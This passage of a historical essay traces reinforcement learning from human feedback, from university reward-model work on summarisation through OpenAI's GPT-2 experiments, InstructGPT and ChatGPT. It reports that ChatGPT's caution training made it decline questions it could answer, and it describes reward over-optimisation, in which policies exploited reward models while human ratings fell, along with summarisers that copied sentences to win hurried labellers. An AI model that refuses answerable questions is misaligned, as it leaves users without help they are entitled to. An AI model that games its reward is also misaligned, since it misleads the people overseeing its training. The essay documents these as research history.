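Gao, Meyer and Gurevych removed the first of these limits, working with Florian Böhm at Darmstadt and two researchers at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm et al., 2019) trained a single reward model that could score a summary of any news article. It was published in September 2019, the same month as OpenAI's first paper on language models.

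The Darmstadt team used existing human judgements for training. Another group had paid crowd workers to rate 2,500 summaries of 500 articles and had released the data. The team first used these ratings to test ROUGE. Of the summaries that scored well on ROUGE, people had rated only about 40 percent as good, so a system that maximises ROUGE often favours summaries that people don't consider good.

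Their best reward model used BERT, a large pretrained transformer, to turn the article and the summary into lists of numbers, which a small network converted into a score. The team tried predicting each rating directly, then tried turning the ratings into pairs and fitting the Bradley–Terry formula, which worked slightly better. This is consistent with the Heidelberg result, because people had given ratings in both cases and only the way of learning from them changed. Of the summaries the better version picked out, 56 percent were good.

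The researchers used the reward model to train two existing summarisers. The first selected sentences from each article, and five people rated its summaries of 30 articles at 2.52 out of 3 on average, against 2.27 and 1.66 for two leading systems. The second also rewrote the sentences it selected. On 20 articles, three people preferred the version trained on the learned reward in 75 percent of cases and the version trained on ROUGE in 15 percent. Both summarisers had lower ROUGE scores than most of their rivals, as expected if ROUGE is a poor measure of what people like.

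These tests were small, and the reward model improved only the choice of sentences. The part of the second system that rewrote the sentences had learned by imitation and did not change. It made mistakes such as saying that one boxer had promised to be on time when his opponent had made the promise.

Böhm and colleagues came closest to the method OpenAI would use, but several differences mattered. Their ratings covered summaries by older systems, so nobody corrected the reward model when the new summarisers produced something unfamiliar. They used no KL penalty, though the sentence-selecting summariser got a small hand-tuned bonus for choosing one of an article's first three sentences. They left BERT's weights unchanged because they had too little data and adjusting them would have taken a lot of computing power. They also did not use a large pretrained transformer to write the summaries.

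The German Research Foundation and a German-Israeli research programme supported the work. Böhm and colleagues released their code and suggested using learned rewards for translation and dialogue next.

### Who knew about the 2017 paper

Citations help to establish which of these projects would probably have happened without OpenAI and DeepMind.

| Work | Source of the reward in training | Reward model | KL penalty | Cites the 2017 paper |
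|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues, 2016 | Hand-written rules | No | Yes | No, appeared earlier |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2017 | Simulated ratings | No | No | No |
| Kreutzer and colleagues, 2018 | Human ratings or comparisons, with added BLEU scores | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gao, Meyer and Gurevych, 2018 | Simulated comparisons | Yes | No | Yes |
| Jaques and colleagues, 2019 | People's replies | No | Yes | Yes |
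| Böhm and colleagues, 2019 | Existing human ratings | Yes | No | No, but cites Kreutzer and Gao |

Only the first two look independent, and neither used a reward model fitted to human judgements. Böhm and colleagues did not cite the OpenAI and DeepMind paper, but three of the six had cited it a year earlier in *APRIL*, so those three knew of it.

However, a citation does not show that the work depended on the cited paper. Kreutzer and Riezler had already trained translation systems from simulated ratings in 2017, and their stated aim in 2018 was to show that this also worked with real people. They took the formula for comparisons from Christiano and colleagues' paper, but their best result came from ordinary regression on ratings, which did not need it. The Heidelberg group would probably have reached a learned reward for translation without that paper. This is less clear for the Darmstadt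 group, although the Bradley–Terry model and the combination of comparisons with reinforcement learning were also available from Wirth, Fürnkranz and others.

None of the six projects trained a large pretrained transformer as the policy, and none kept paying for new comparisons of the policy's outputs as the policy changed. The largest set of paid judgements used for training was the 2,500 rated summaries, which another group had collected. In 2020, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* still called the question of how best to learn from real people's feedback "scarcely researched".

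## OpenAI moves the method to language models, 2017–2020

OpenAI was better placed than the university groups to try human feedback on large language models, because it was building such models. It still took more than two years to publish a result. Paul Christiano made a first attempt in mid-2017, around when the paper on robots and Atari games came out, but it went badly.

### From a failed prototype to a larger team

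Alec Radford, who worked on language models at OpenAI, helped Christiano build the prototype. It used an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, a type of recurrent network then commonly used for text. Christiano later recalled that the results did not look promising enough to scale up. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Amodei said that some things are very hard for such networks to represent because they cannot look far back in a text, as transformers can. He was speaking about language models in general, but the same weakness may have hurt the prototype.

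Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI around the same time. He wanted to start with human feedback and then move on to debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges which is right. Christiano hoped to move on to amplification, in which AI assistants help a person make judgements too hard to make alone. Both ideas need systems that can use language, and Christiano says Irving was more convinced than he was that they should work on language models.

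Irving started a larger team in 2018. Christiano had planned to finish a version with language models in the first half of that year, a schedule that by his own estimate was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI was still developing its language model GPT-2, so the team had to build much of the software for working with large models as it went. The team completed its first project in 2019. Irving then left for DeepMind, and Christiano led the team until he left OpenAI at the start of 2021, when Jan Leike took over.

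### Did human feedback drive the scaling of GPT?

Language models improved greatly between the prototype and the first published result. If OpenAI made them larger so that human feedback would be useful, then the early feedback work helped create the models that RLHF later depended on.

There is some evidence that interest in RLHF helped motivate the scaling of language models at OpenAI. In *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the founders of Anthropic, one speaker, apparently Amodei, calls RLHF on language models "the whole reason for scaling these models up", since the existing models weren't smart enough for it. Another founder says Amodei's safety team at OpenAI also worked on scaling to forecast AI trends, hoping the forecasts would make people take safety seriously.

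Amodei gave Patel a different account. He said that Radford's first GPT model had convinced him, because it had only learned to predict text but needed just a little further training to do many other tasks. He also said that the quality of the models had limited work on debate, since two models must argue coherently enough for a person to judge them. According to Anthropic's statement of its views on AI safety, members of its future founding team had also found in 2019 that language models improve predictably with size and data, which partly justified training GPT-3, a much larger model.

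Feedback was therefore a real motive for some of the people who led the scaling, but "the whole reason" is probably an exaggeration. The speakers were recalling events years later, after founding a company on the belief that safety research needs large models. Amodei's website says he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and co-invented RLHF. The second claim is reasonable for the version he and his co-authors scaled up in 2017, though the Paris group had the basic approach six years earlier.

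### Teaching GPT-2 a style

For the 2019 project, Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data, recruited people to read a prompt and choose the best of four responses.

The reward model started as a copy of the language model, so it did not have to learn English from the comparisons. With four scores r₀ to r₃, and b as the number of the response the person chose, the loss is

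loss = −log( exp(r_b) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃)) )

With two responses, this becomes the Bradley–Terry loss. If four responses have scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the first has a 53 percent chance of being chosen under the model. The loss is about 0.63 if the person chooses the first response and 2.63 if they choose the last.

The team also tried to use a single network as both reward model and policy, which would have saved computing power. This failed because the policy trained on 2 million pieces of its own text, while the reward model had at most 60,000 human choices. Repeating the choices often enough to make up the difference caused the reward model to memorise them.

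The first tasks were to continue passages from novels, either in a positive and happy way or with vivid physical description. Ziegler and colleagues began with a controlled test that replaced the human labellers with a program that recognised positive Amazon reviews. With 20,000 to 60,000 of the program's choices, the method did nearly as well as reinforcement learning trained directly on its scores.

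A known reward also made it possible to work out how good a policy could get. For a given KL penalty β, the best possible policy is

π_opt(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

where ρ is the original language model. Suppose that two continuations are equally likely under ρ and that their rewards differ by 1. With β at 1, the best policy writes the better one about 2.7 times as often. With β at 0.1, it does so about 22,000 times as often. A small β therefore makes the policy concentrate on whatever scores highest. The trained policy fell well short of this optimum after 2 million continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

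Runs with the same β sometimes drifted by very different amounts. For the tests with people, the team chose a target for the KL divergence and let the penalty adjust itself:

error = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

If the target is 10 and the policy has drifted to 12, the error is 0.2 and β rises by 2 percent. This adjustment repeats throughout training, so the penalty keeps rising while the policy stays too far from the original model. In the controlled test, a policy with no penalty produced strings of repeated words such as "easily easily easily".

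Labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 human comparisons to the original GPT-2 in 88 percent of cases for positive text and 86 percent for descriptive text. They also preferred it 77 percent of the time to a model trained on the scores of the Amazon review program, which is good evidence that asking people worked better than using a ready-made substitute. Raising the number of comparisons to 20,000 made little difference.

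It also made little difference whether people judged only the original model's text or kept judging the policy's text as it changed, although collecting all the comparisons at the start had caused serious failures in the 2017 experiments. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that style is easy to learn, since pretrained language models can recognise sentiment from very few examples. The policy had also stayed fairly close to the original model, so the reward model rarely had to score unfamiliar text.

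In one run, a change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people liked least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug flipped the sign of the KL penalty, and the text stayed fluent. The instructions told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested giving labellers a way to stop training, like the cord that lets any worker stop a Toyota production line.

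### Summaries that copied

Summarisation was much harder. The team trained models on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and on posts from the discussion site Reddit, whose users often add a short summary marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). This time the team collected up to 60,000 choices for each dataset and kept updating the reward model during training.

The labellers' verdict looked like a triumph:

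| The feedback-trained model against | Reddit: share preferring it | News: share preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The last row explains the others by showing that the feedback-trained model had learned to copy. It took whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time on Reddit and 98 percent of the time on news. Labellers preferred the source's first three sentences to the model's summaries.

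The model was somewhat selective in what it copied. On Reddit, 28 percent of its summaries reproduced the first three words of the post, but only 0.2 percent did when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". The original GPT-2 never copied these openings, however, so human feedback may not have taught the model to avoid them.

An advantage of copying was that copied sentences are usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found that 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. The model that imitated human summaries produced only 8 and 19 accurate ones. Its errors often came from swapping names or merging unrelated sentences.

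OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) acknowledged that the labellers' preferences did not always match the researchers' own. The instructions asked labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and labellers in a hurry may have favoured copied sentences because they were the easiest to check. Two researchers picked the same response out of four about 60 percent of the time, but a researcher and a labeller did so only about 40 percent of the time. Random choice would produce 25 percent agreement.

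Continuous labelling made careless work hard to catch in time. The system needed answers quickly, and by the time anyone identified the labeller, some of their choices had already trained the reward model. The team could not easily give up continuous labelling, because summaries seemed to need fresh feedback. In 64 or 71 percent of cases (the paper gives both figures), labellers preferred the continuously updated Reddit model to one trained only on judgements of the original GPT-2's output. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that they should instead collect judgements in large batches and retrain between them.

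### Closer work with labellers

In the next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained only on Reddit posts, because copying the opening of a news article already gives a good summary. They kept about 123,000 posts with human summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Around two thirds of the posts were about relationships.

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves and discussed their disagreements with a few labellers. They then hired a larger group through the freelance marketplace Upwork and two labelling companies, one of which was Scale AI, and paid them by the hour so that nobody earned more by rushing. During paid training, new labellers could see which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Labellers did not stay if they worked too slowly or disagreed with the researchers too often. Those who stayed could ask questions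 in a shared chat room, come to office hours or discuss difficult cases by video call.

Labellers also had to write what each summary seemed to mean before they saw the original post. This step exposed summaries that made no sense on their own but could look clear to someone who already knew the story. Labellers then compared two summaries, using a nine-point scale to record how confident they were.

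On a sample of comparisons, labellers now agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73 percent of the time. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2019, because a random choice between two summaries would agree half the time. But labellers no longer agreed with researchers less often than researchers agreed with one another. Dropping uncertain answers or weaker labellers to improve the data further generally made the reward model less accurate.

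Training followed the order that InstructGPT later used, starting with a model that learned to imitate the Reddit users' summaries. The reward model learned from 64,832 comparisons. The main models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters and resembled GPT-3.

Labellers preferred the smaller feedback-trained model's summaries to human-written ones 61 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. For the larger feedback-trained model, the figure was about 65 percent after a correction for length. The models had learned to write longer summaries, and length accounted for about a third of the larger model's advantage over imitation. When labellers rated summaries individually, they gave full marks to 45 percent of the larger model's summaries and 23 percent of the human-written ones.

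The models also worked on news articles, which they had never been trained on. This is more impressive than their results on Reddit, where users write summaries for free and often carelessly. The larger model did almost as well on news as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, even though its summaries were about half as long. The reward model had evidently learned something about summaries in general, since its choices on news matched labellers' preferences 66.5 percent of the time, and two labellers agreed with each other 66.9 percent of the time.

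Stiennon and colleagues did not test how well a model would do if they put the same effort into better examples for it to imitate. They had wanted to hire people to write high-quality summaries for comparison but could not afford to, because collecting the judgements had already taken thousands of hours. The experiment therefore shows that human feedback beats imitating ordinary Reddit users. It provides much less evidence about Christiano's later claim that imitation works nearly as well, because that claim presumably assumes good examples.

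### When a higher score means a worse summary

A reward model is trained on only a limited range of summaries, so Stiennon and colleagues tested how far they could optimize a policy against it before its scores stopped indicating summary quality. They trained several policies against the same reward model with different KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

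Light optimisation against the reward model improved the summaries, as the model predicted. With further optimisation, the predicted quality kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries levelled off and then fell. Under the heaviest optimisation, people preferred the summaries that the reward model scored lower. Researchers call this over-optimisation of the reward model.

A made-up example shows the effect of the penalty. Suppose a normal, good summary has a score of 3 and a log-ratio of 0.5, meaning that the policy has barely drifted to produce it. A strange summary that people would hate has a score of 6, because the reward model has never seen anything like it, and a log-ratio of 5. With β at 1, the penalised rewards are 2.5 for the good summary and 1 for the strange one. With β at 0.1, they are 2.95 and 5.5, so the policy learns to write the strange summary and its average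 score goes up.

The 2017 agent that endlessly repeated the same rally in Pong was an earlier case of the same problem. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues measured the problem on a language model and found the point at which human ratings start to fall. Developers can't find this point from the reward model's scores, which keep rising, so they have to keep asking people to judge the outputs. The experiment used an earlier and weaker reward model, so the exact turning point does not apply to the final models.

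The researchers also checked whether a formula would have been safer to optimise than a learned reward model. In a simpler test, they had a model write many summaries of each post and kept the one that scored highest, either on the reward model or on ROUGE, the standard word-overlap score. With ROUGE, quality peaked after less optimisation and at a much lower level.

The larger reward model was biased towards longer summaries. The team asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the new version 76 percent of the time, while the reward model preferred it only 63 percent of the time.

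### What changed between 2019 and 2020

| | Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the policy | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters |
| Starting point for reinforcement learning | Pretrained GPT-2, in the main version | A model already trained to imitate summaries |
| Question for labellers | Which of four is best? | Which of two is better, and how sure are you? |
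| Timing of the labels for summaries | Continuous, during training | Large batches between training runs |
| Labellers | Managed by Scale AI | Trained and supervised by the researchers |
| Labels for Reddit summaries | Up to 60,000 | 64,832 |
| PPO's estimate of expected reward | In the same network as the policy | In a separate network |
| KL penalty on Reddit (β) | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The number of labels hardly changed, so something else must have caused the improvement. Ziegler and colleagues blamed the quality of their data, and the second paper's results fit that explanation. But the team changed several things at once and never trained the old model on the new data, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

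The model that reinforcement learning started from probably mattered too. In 2019 the team had also tried reinforcement learning on a GPT-2 that had first learned to imitate summaries. That version copied whole sentences only 6 percent of the time on Reddit and 30 percent on news, but it was much less accurate than the copying model, which the 2019 labellers preferred. Better labelling and a stronger model may each have been of limited use without the other, since labellers can reward a good paraphrase only if the model can write one.

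PPO, like the algorithm used for Atari games in 2017, estimates how much reward to expect. Using a separate network for this estimate was a smaller technical fix. When the estimate shares a network with the policy, early corrections to it can damage what the policy learned in pretraining.

### What the team took from others

The team used a network design, pretrained models and a reinforcement learning algorithm that others had built. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on machine translation. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2018 that a transformer trained to predict text could adapt to many language tasks, and they followed this with GPT-2 in 2019. The larger models of 2020 came from colleagues working on GPT-3, including Tom Brown and Ben Mann.

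John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published proximal policy optimization (PPO) in July 2017, a month too late for "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" to use it. They designed it for reinforcement learning in general and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO compares how likely an action is under the updated policy with how likely it was under the policy that produced it. Once the ratio of the two moves outside a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2, the algorithm gives no further credit for moving it in the same direction. This limits how much one lucky answer can change the policy. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" (2019) used a version of PPO from OpenAI's public code library.

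The transformer came from outside OpenAI, while pretraining and PPO came from within OpenAI but outside the feedback team. Radford co-wrote both of the team's papers, and the team could use large models before most other researchers had anything similar. The team combined these techniques, developed a working method for managing labellers, and provided evidence that the resulting models could beat much larger ones trained by imitation. It also released its comparisons, so other groups could train reward models without hiring labellers.

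A well-funded university could have paid for the last stage. Reinforcement learning on the larger model took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for about 320 days. At the prices the 2017 team had assumed, this would cost $8,000, and 2,000 hours of labelling would add about $14,500. Both figures are probably too low, because large models need more expensive processors and the labellers may have earned more than the minimum wage. Pretraining was a much bigger obstacle. Each model had first learned from 200 to 300 billion tokens of text, and few universities could have paid for that in 2020.

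## InstructGPT and ChatGPT: the method becomes a product

After the work on summaries, OpenAI's alignment team turned to GPT-3, which the company was already selling through an API (application programming interface). The API let customers' software send text to the model and receive a continuation, but GPT-3 often failed to do what customers asked. Jan Leike gave an example to Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*. If a customer asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might produce more requests of the same kind, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old.

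Ryan Lowe and Leike led the project that fixed this, InstructGPT. On a podcast from the AI monitoring company Arize, Lowe recalled that alignment work at OpenAI had begun with a small team, which did the early RLHF research. Lowe, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Paul Christiano had co-written the 2020 paper on summaries, and InstructGPT kept nearly all of that paper's algorithm. When OpenAI announced the models in January 2022, it called RLHF "an existing technique" and said this was the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product. The project's new contributions were practical. It used requests from real users, organised labellers to judge almost any kind of text, and produced a system that customers could use.

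### Where the instructions came from

The team needed examples of people giving instructions, but customers rarely gave GPT-3 instructions because it did not reliably follow them. Instead, customers wrote the start of a pattern for it to continue. To sort companies by industry, for example, a customer might list a few companies with their categories, then name another company and stop where its category should go.

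Labellers therefore wrote the first instructions themselves. Some were tasks of any kind, some included sample questions and answers, and some were based on the uses people had described when applying for access to the API. The team trained a model to imitate the labellers' answers and made a beta version available in early 2021 on the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. The team then trained later versions on the instructions customers entered there.

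Whenever users switched to an InstructGPT model, OpenAI notified them that it could train on their prompts. The team used no text from customers' finished products, where informed consent was harder to get. It also filtered out personal information and near-duplicates, and used at most about 200 prompts per customer.

Labellers sorted the prompts by purpose. About 46 percent were requests to generate text such as a story or an advertisement, 12 percent were open questions and 11 percent were requests for ideas. Only 4 percent were requests for summaries, the subject of the 2020 paper.

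These requests were more useful for training than a much larger amount of public data. Ouyang and colleagues also trained the largest GPT-3 separately on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks. Labellers preferred the FLAN model to one trained on about 13,000 of the team's own examples only 30 percent of the time, and the T0 model only 27 percent. The public collections concentrate on tasks that a program can mark automatically, such as classification and answering questions. Those two tasks made up only about 18 percent of what customers wanted. An outside group could have paid people to invent instructions, as OpenAI did at first, but it would have had to guess what users would ask for.

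OpenAI's customers were not representative either. For most of the project, people had to join a waiting list to use the API, and the first names on it came from OpenAI's own employees.

### Forty labellers and their instructions

The team hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, as it had for its work on summaries. The new work covered a far wider range of subjects, some of them sensitive, so candidates took a screening test. The researchers checked whether candidates agreed with them on which passages were sensitive and how to rank answers. Candidates also wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts. Those who passed were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia.

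The labellers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, about as often as the researchers on the summaries project had. A second group, which had not taken the test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3 percent of the time. To save money, the team had only one person label most comparisons, so the data seldom showed where people disagreed.

The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first did, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it. The team tested the reward model similarly, dividing the labellers into five groups and training on four at a time. The resulting reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6 percent of those made by the group left out.

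The instructions to labellers changed during the project. Labellers put helpfulness to the user first when they produced training data, even if a request was potentially harmful. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers cared most about those. Ouyang and colleagues left training the model to refuse requests for later work, and called its tendency to follow harmful instructions perhaps its greatest limitation.

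### The three stages

The prompts for each stage came from different mixtures of labellers and customers.

| Stage | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The first row makes the labellers' output look larger than it was. The team often built several training examples from one instruction by attaching different sample questions and answers to it. The labellers' answers to their own prompts were also short, averaging 38 tokens.

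During supervised fine-tuning, the model went through the examples 16 times. It was already overfitting after the first pass, according to the usual test of how well a model predicts answers it has not seen. The team continued because later passes still improved both its reward-model scores and people's ratings.

The reward model was trained on far more comparisons than the one for summaries. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, so 33,207 prompts yielded at least 199,000 comparisons, against about 65,000 in 2020. But pairs from the same ranking overlap, so that each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight comparisons. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. The team solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt at once. This also saved a lot of computation, because the reward model had to score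 each answer only once.

Reinforcement learning worked much as it had for summaries. Researchers could repeat the last two stages by collecting comparisons of the new policy's answers, although most comparisons were of answers from models trained only with supervised fine-tuning.

### Mixing pretraining text back in

The one notable change to the algorithm addressed a loss of performance. Reinforcement learning on customers' prompts had made the model worse than GPT-3 at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this loss an "alignment tax" and worried that developers might not bother with alignment if it meant giving up performance.

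Their solution was to keep training the policy on ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining while it learned from the reward model. It maximised

average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ × average of log π(z)

The first part is the usual penalised reward, with the supervised fine-tuned model, π_SFT, as the reference. In the second part, z is a passage of pretraining text, and log π(z) is higher when the policy predicts the passage well. The coefficient γ sets the weight of this second part.

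Suppose a change to the policy raises the average penalised reward by 0.5 but lowers the average log-probability of pretraining text by 2. With γ at 0, the change raises the training objective by 0.5, so training favours it. With γ at 0.5, the drop in log-probability subtracts 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the objective falls by 0.5 and training discourages the change.

Strengthening the KL penalty by raising β did not do the same job. The reward fell considerably, and performance on two reading tests, SQuAD and DROP, never fully recovered. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results. This is probably because the KL penalty measures drift only on answers to customers' prompts. A policy can stay close to the reference model on those prompts and still lose skills they rarely require.

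Mixing in pretraining text reduced the performance losses on all the tests without making the answers noticeably less popular with labellers. The model outperformed GPT-3 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage, but still did worse than GPT-3 on SQuAD, DROP and translation.

### A small model preferred to a large one

Labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. GPT-3 does better when a prompt begins with a few example instructions and good answers, so Lowe and his colleague Diogo Almeida each spent an hour looking for the best such opening. When GPT-3 used Almeida's, the better of the two, labellers still preferred InstructGPT 71 percent of the time.

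The test prompts came from customers whose data the team had not used in training. Those customers had written them for InstructGPT, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The researchers therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and the results hardly changed.

OpenAI described the training as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had but that customers struggled to bring out with prompts. It did not make the small model more capable than the large one. The labellers' preference for the small model shows how much of a large model's value was lost when it did not do what people asked.

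The results on truthfulness were good but less dramatic. On tasks that should use only the information in the prompt, such as summarising a document, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. The team also tested the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. In the March 2022 preprint, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the conference version they wrote only "more often". Human graders found a small but significant improvement, except in the main version of the smallest model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Two of TruthfulQA's creators had pointed out that the automatic scores exaggerated the gains.

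How toxic InstructGPT's output was depended largely on the instructions. When the prompt asked for a respectful answer, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without that request, the two models were about equally toxic. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's, because it had learned to follow instructions. InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3 on two standard tests.

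InstructGPT also made mistakes that the researchers attributed to its training. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Few of its training prompts contained false premises like this one. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected it did this because they had told labellers to reward modesty about uncertain claims.

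InstructGPT could also follow some instructions in other languages and answer questions about computer code, although such prompts were rare in its training data. At a Scale AI event, Ouyang suggested that this ability came from the variety of customers' requests.

### How much of the gain needed reinforcement learning

Labellers preferred the model trained only to imitate human-written answers, through supervised fine-tuning, to GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given a well-chosen prompt. Some of the improvement therefore needed neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. But labellers preferred the full InstructGPT to the fine-tuned model 73 percent of the time, often enough for customers to notice the difference. The team achieved this further improvement using people's rankings, without asking them to write more answers.

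The 73 percent probably overstates the effect of reinforcement learning itself. Labellers had written 89 percent of the prompts used for supervised fine-tuning, while 80 percent of the reward model's prompts and all of those used with PPO came from customers. The final test also used customers' prompts, so the full model had far more practice on the kind of request in the test. Ouyang and colleagues did not train an imitation model on the same range of prompts. They also did not report a test of imitation on the answers that labellers had ranked highest, though they listed a similar idea among possible alternatives to RLHF. (The supervised model did get a little help from the comparisons, since the team used the reward model's scores to choose which version to keep.)

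Reinforcement learning used more compute than the other method, but both used little compared with pretraining. Researchers measure this compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.

| Training of the 175-billion-parameter model | Petaflop/s-days | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
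| PPO with pretraining text mixed in | 60 | 1.6% |

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment would bring better returns than training larger models. The figures also mean that computing power for RLHF was not a serious obstacle to any company that could pretrain a model like GPT-3, though it still needed labellers, prompts and people who knew how to make the method work.

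### Imitation in text-davinci-002, RLHF in text-davinci-003

In January 2022 OpenAI made InstructGPT the default on its API, though customers could still choose GPT-3. The announcement presented RLHF as InstructGPT's core technique. Text-davinci-002, the strongest instruction-following model for much of that year, was not trained with RLHF, as OpenAI disclosed in an index of models it published in late 2022. Some outside researchers had assumed that it was.

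OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 and its predecessor, text-davinci-001, by a method it called FeedME. Labellers rated answers from OpenAI's models on a scale of 1 to 7, and the new models learned to imitate those that got a 7, along with answers that people had written. Customers therefore seem to have spent most of 2022 using models trained on human feedback but without reinforcement learning against a reward model.

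Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* reports that OpenAI switched to full RLHF with text-davinci-003, which came out a few days before ChatGPT.

The two methods use human judgements differently. Suppose labellers rate 100 answers and give 10 of them a 7. FeedME trains only on those 10, so the new model gets no information about what was wrong with the other 90. A reward model can learn from all 100, and its scores on the policy's own answers can then discourage habits that people would dislike.

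Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 may not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, even though both models came from the GPT-3.5 series, the successor to GPT-3. OpenAI noted that it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time, so any difference between the two could come partly from newer data. The releases do show that OpenAI had a usable commercial substitute for RLHF and later replaced it.

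### How OpenAI trained ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) said in its launch announcement that it had used the same methods as for InstructGPT, with slight differences in how it collected data. It started from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year.

ChatGPT's training differed from InstructGPT's because of the switch to conversation. For supervised fine-tuning, human trainers wrote whole dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant and using suggestions from a model. OpenAI combined these dialogues with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue.

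To collect data for the reward model, OpenAI had trainers chat with the chatbot. It picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives, and had trainers rank them, so they judged each reply in the context of a real conversation. OpenAI then used PPO to train the policy on the resulting reward models, and repeated the process several times. The announcement does not give the number of trainers, dialogues or comparisons, so outsiders cannot compare the effort with InstructGPT's.

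OpenAI attributed several of ChatGPT's faults to the method. The model was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. The reward model for summaries had shown a similar bias two years earlier. OpenAI also blamed over-optimisation, citing work by Stiennon and colleagues and a newer study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton.

ChatGPT also produced false statements that sounded confident. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth to check answers against, and training for more caution made the model decline questions it could have answered correctly. Training the model to imitate people's answers was also flawed, because the best answer depends on what the model has learned rather than what the trainer knows. If a trainer gives the date of an obscure battle and that date is new to the model, the model may learn to supply dates even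 when it has never learned the correct ones.

### The team behind ChatGPT

Christiano, who had left OpenAI almost two years before the launch, later wrote that he thought John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT. The acknowledgements in OpenAI's announcement fit this. Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and lead author of the PPO paper, comes first, followed by Barret Zoph, Christina Kim and Jacob Hilton. Leike, Lowe and Ouyang appear much further down.

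Even so, Schulman's team and the alignment team were closely connected. At least nine of the InstructGPT paper's 20 authors are in the acknowledgements, including Schulman and Hilton. For his article *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (2023), Will Douglas Heaven interviewed four people he credited with helping to build ChatGPT, including Leike, who then led the alignment team. ChatGPT used the alignment team's data as well as its method.

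Schulman told Patel (2024) that OpenAI's instruction-following models were meant to make its pretrained models easier to prompt. He had come to chat partly through his work on WebGPT, though, a 2021 system that answered questions with the help of a web browser and human feedback. Several other WebGPT authors, including Hilton and Kim, also worked on ChatGPT.

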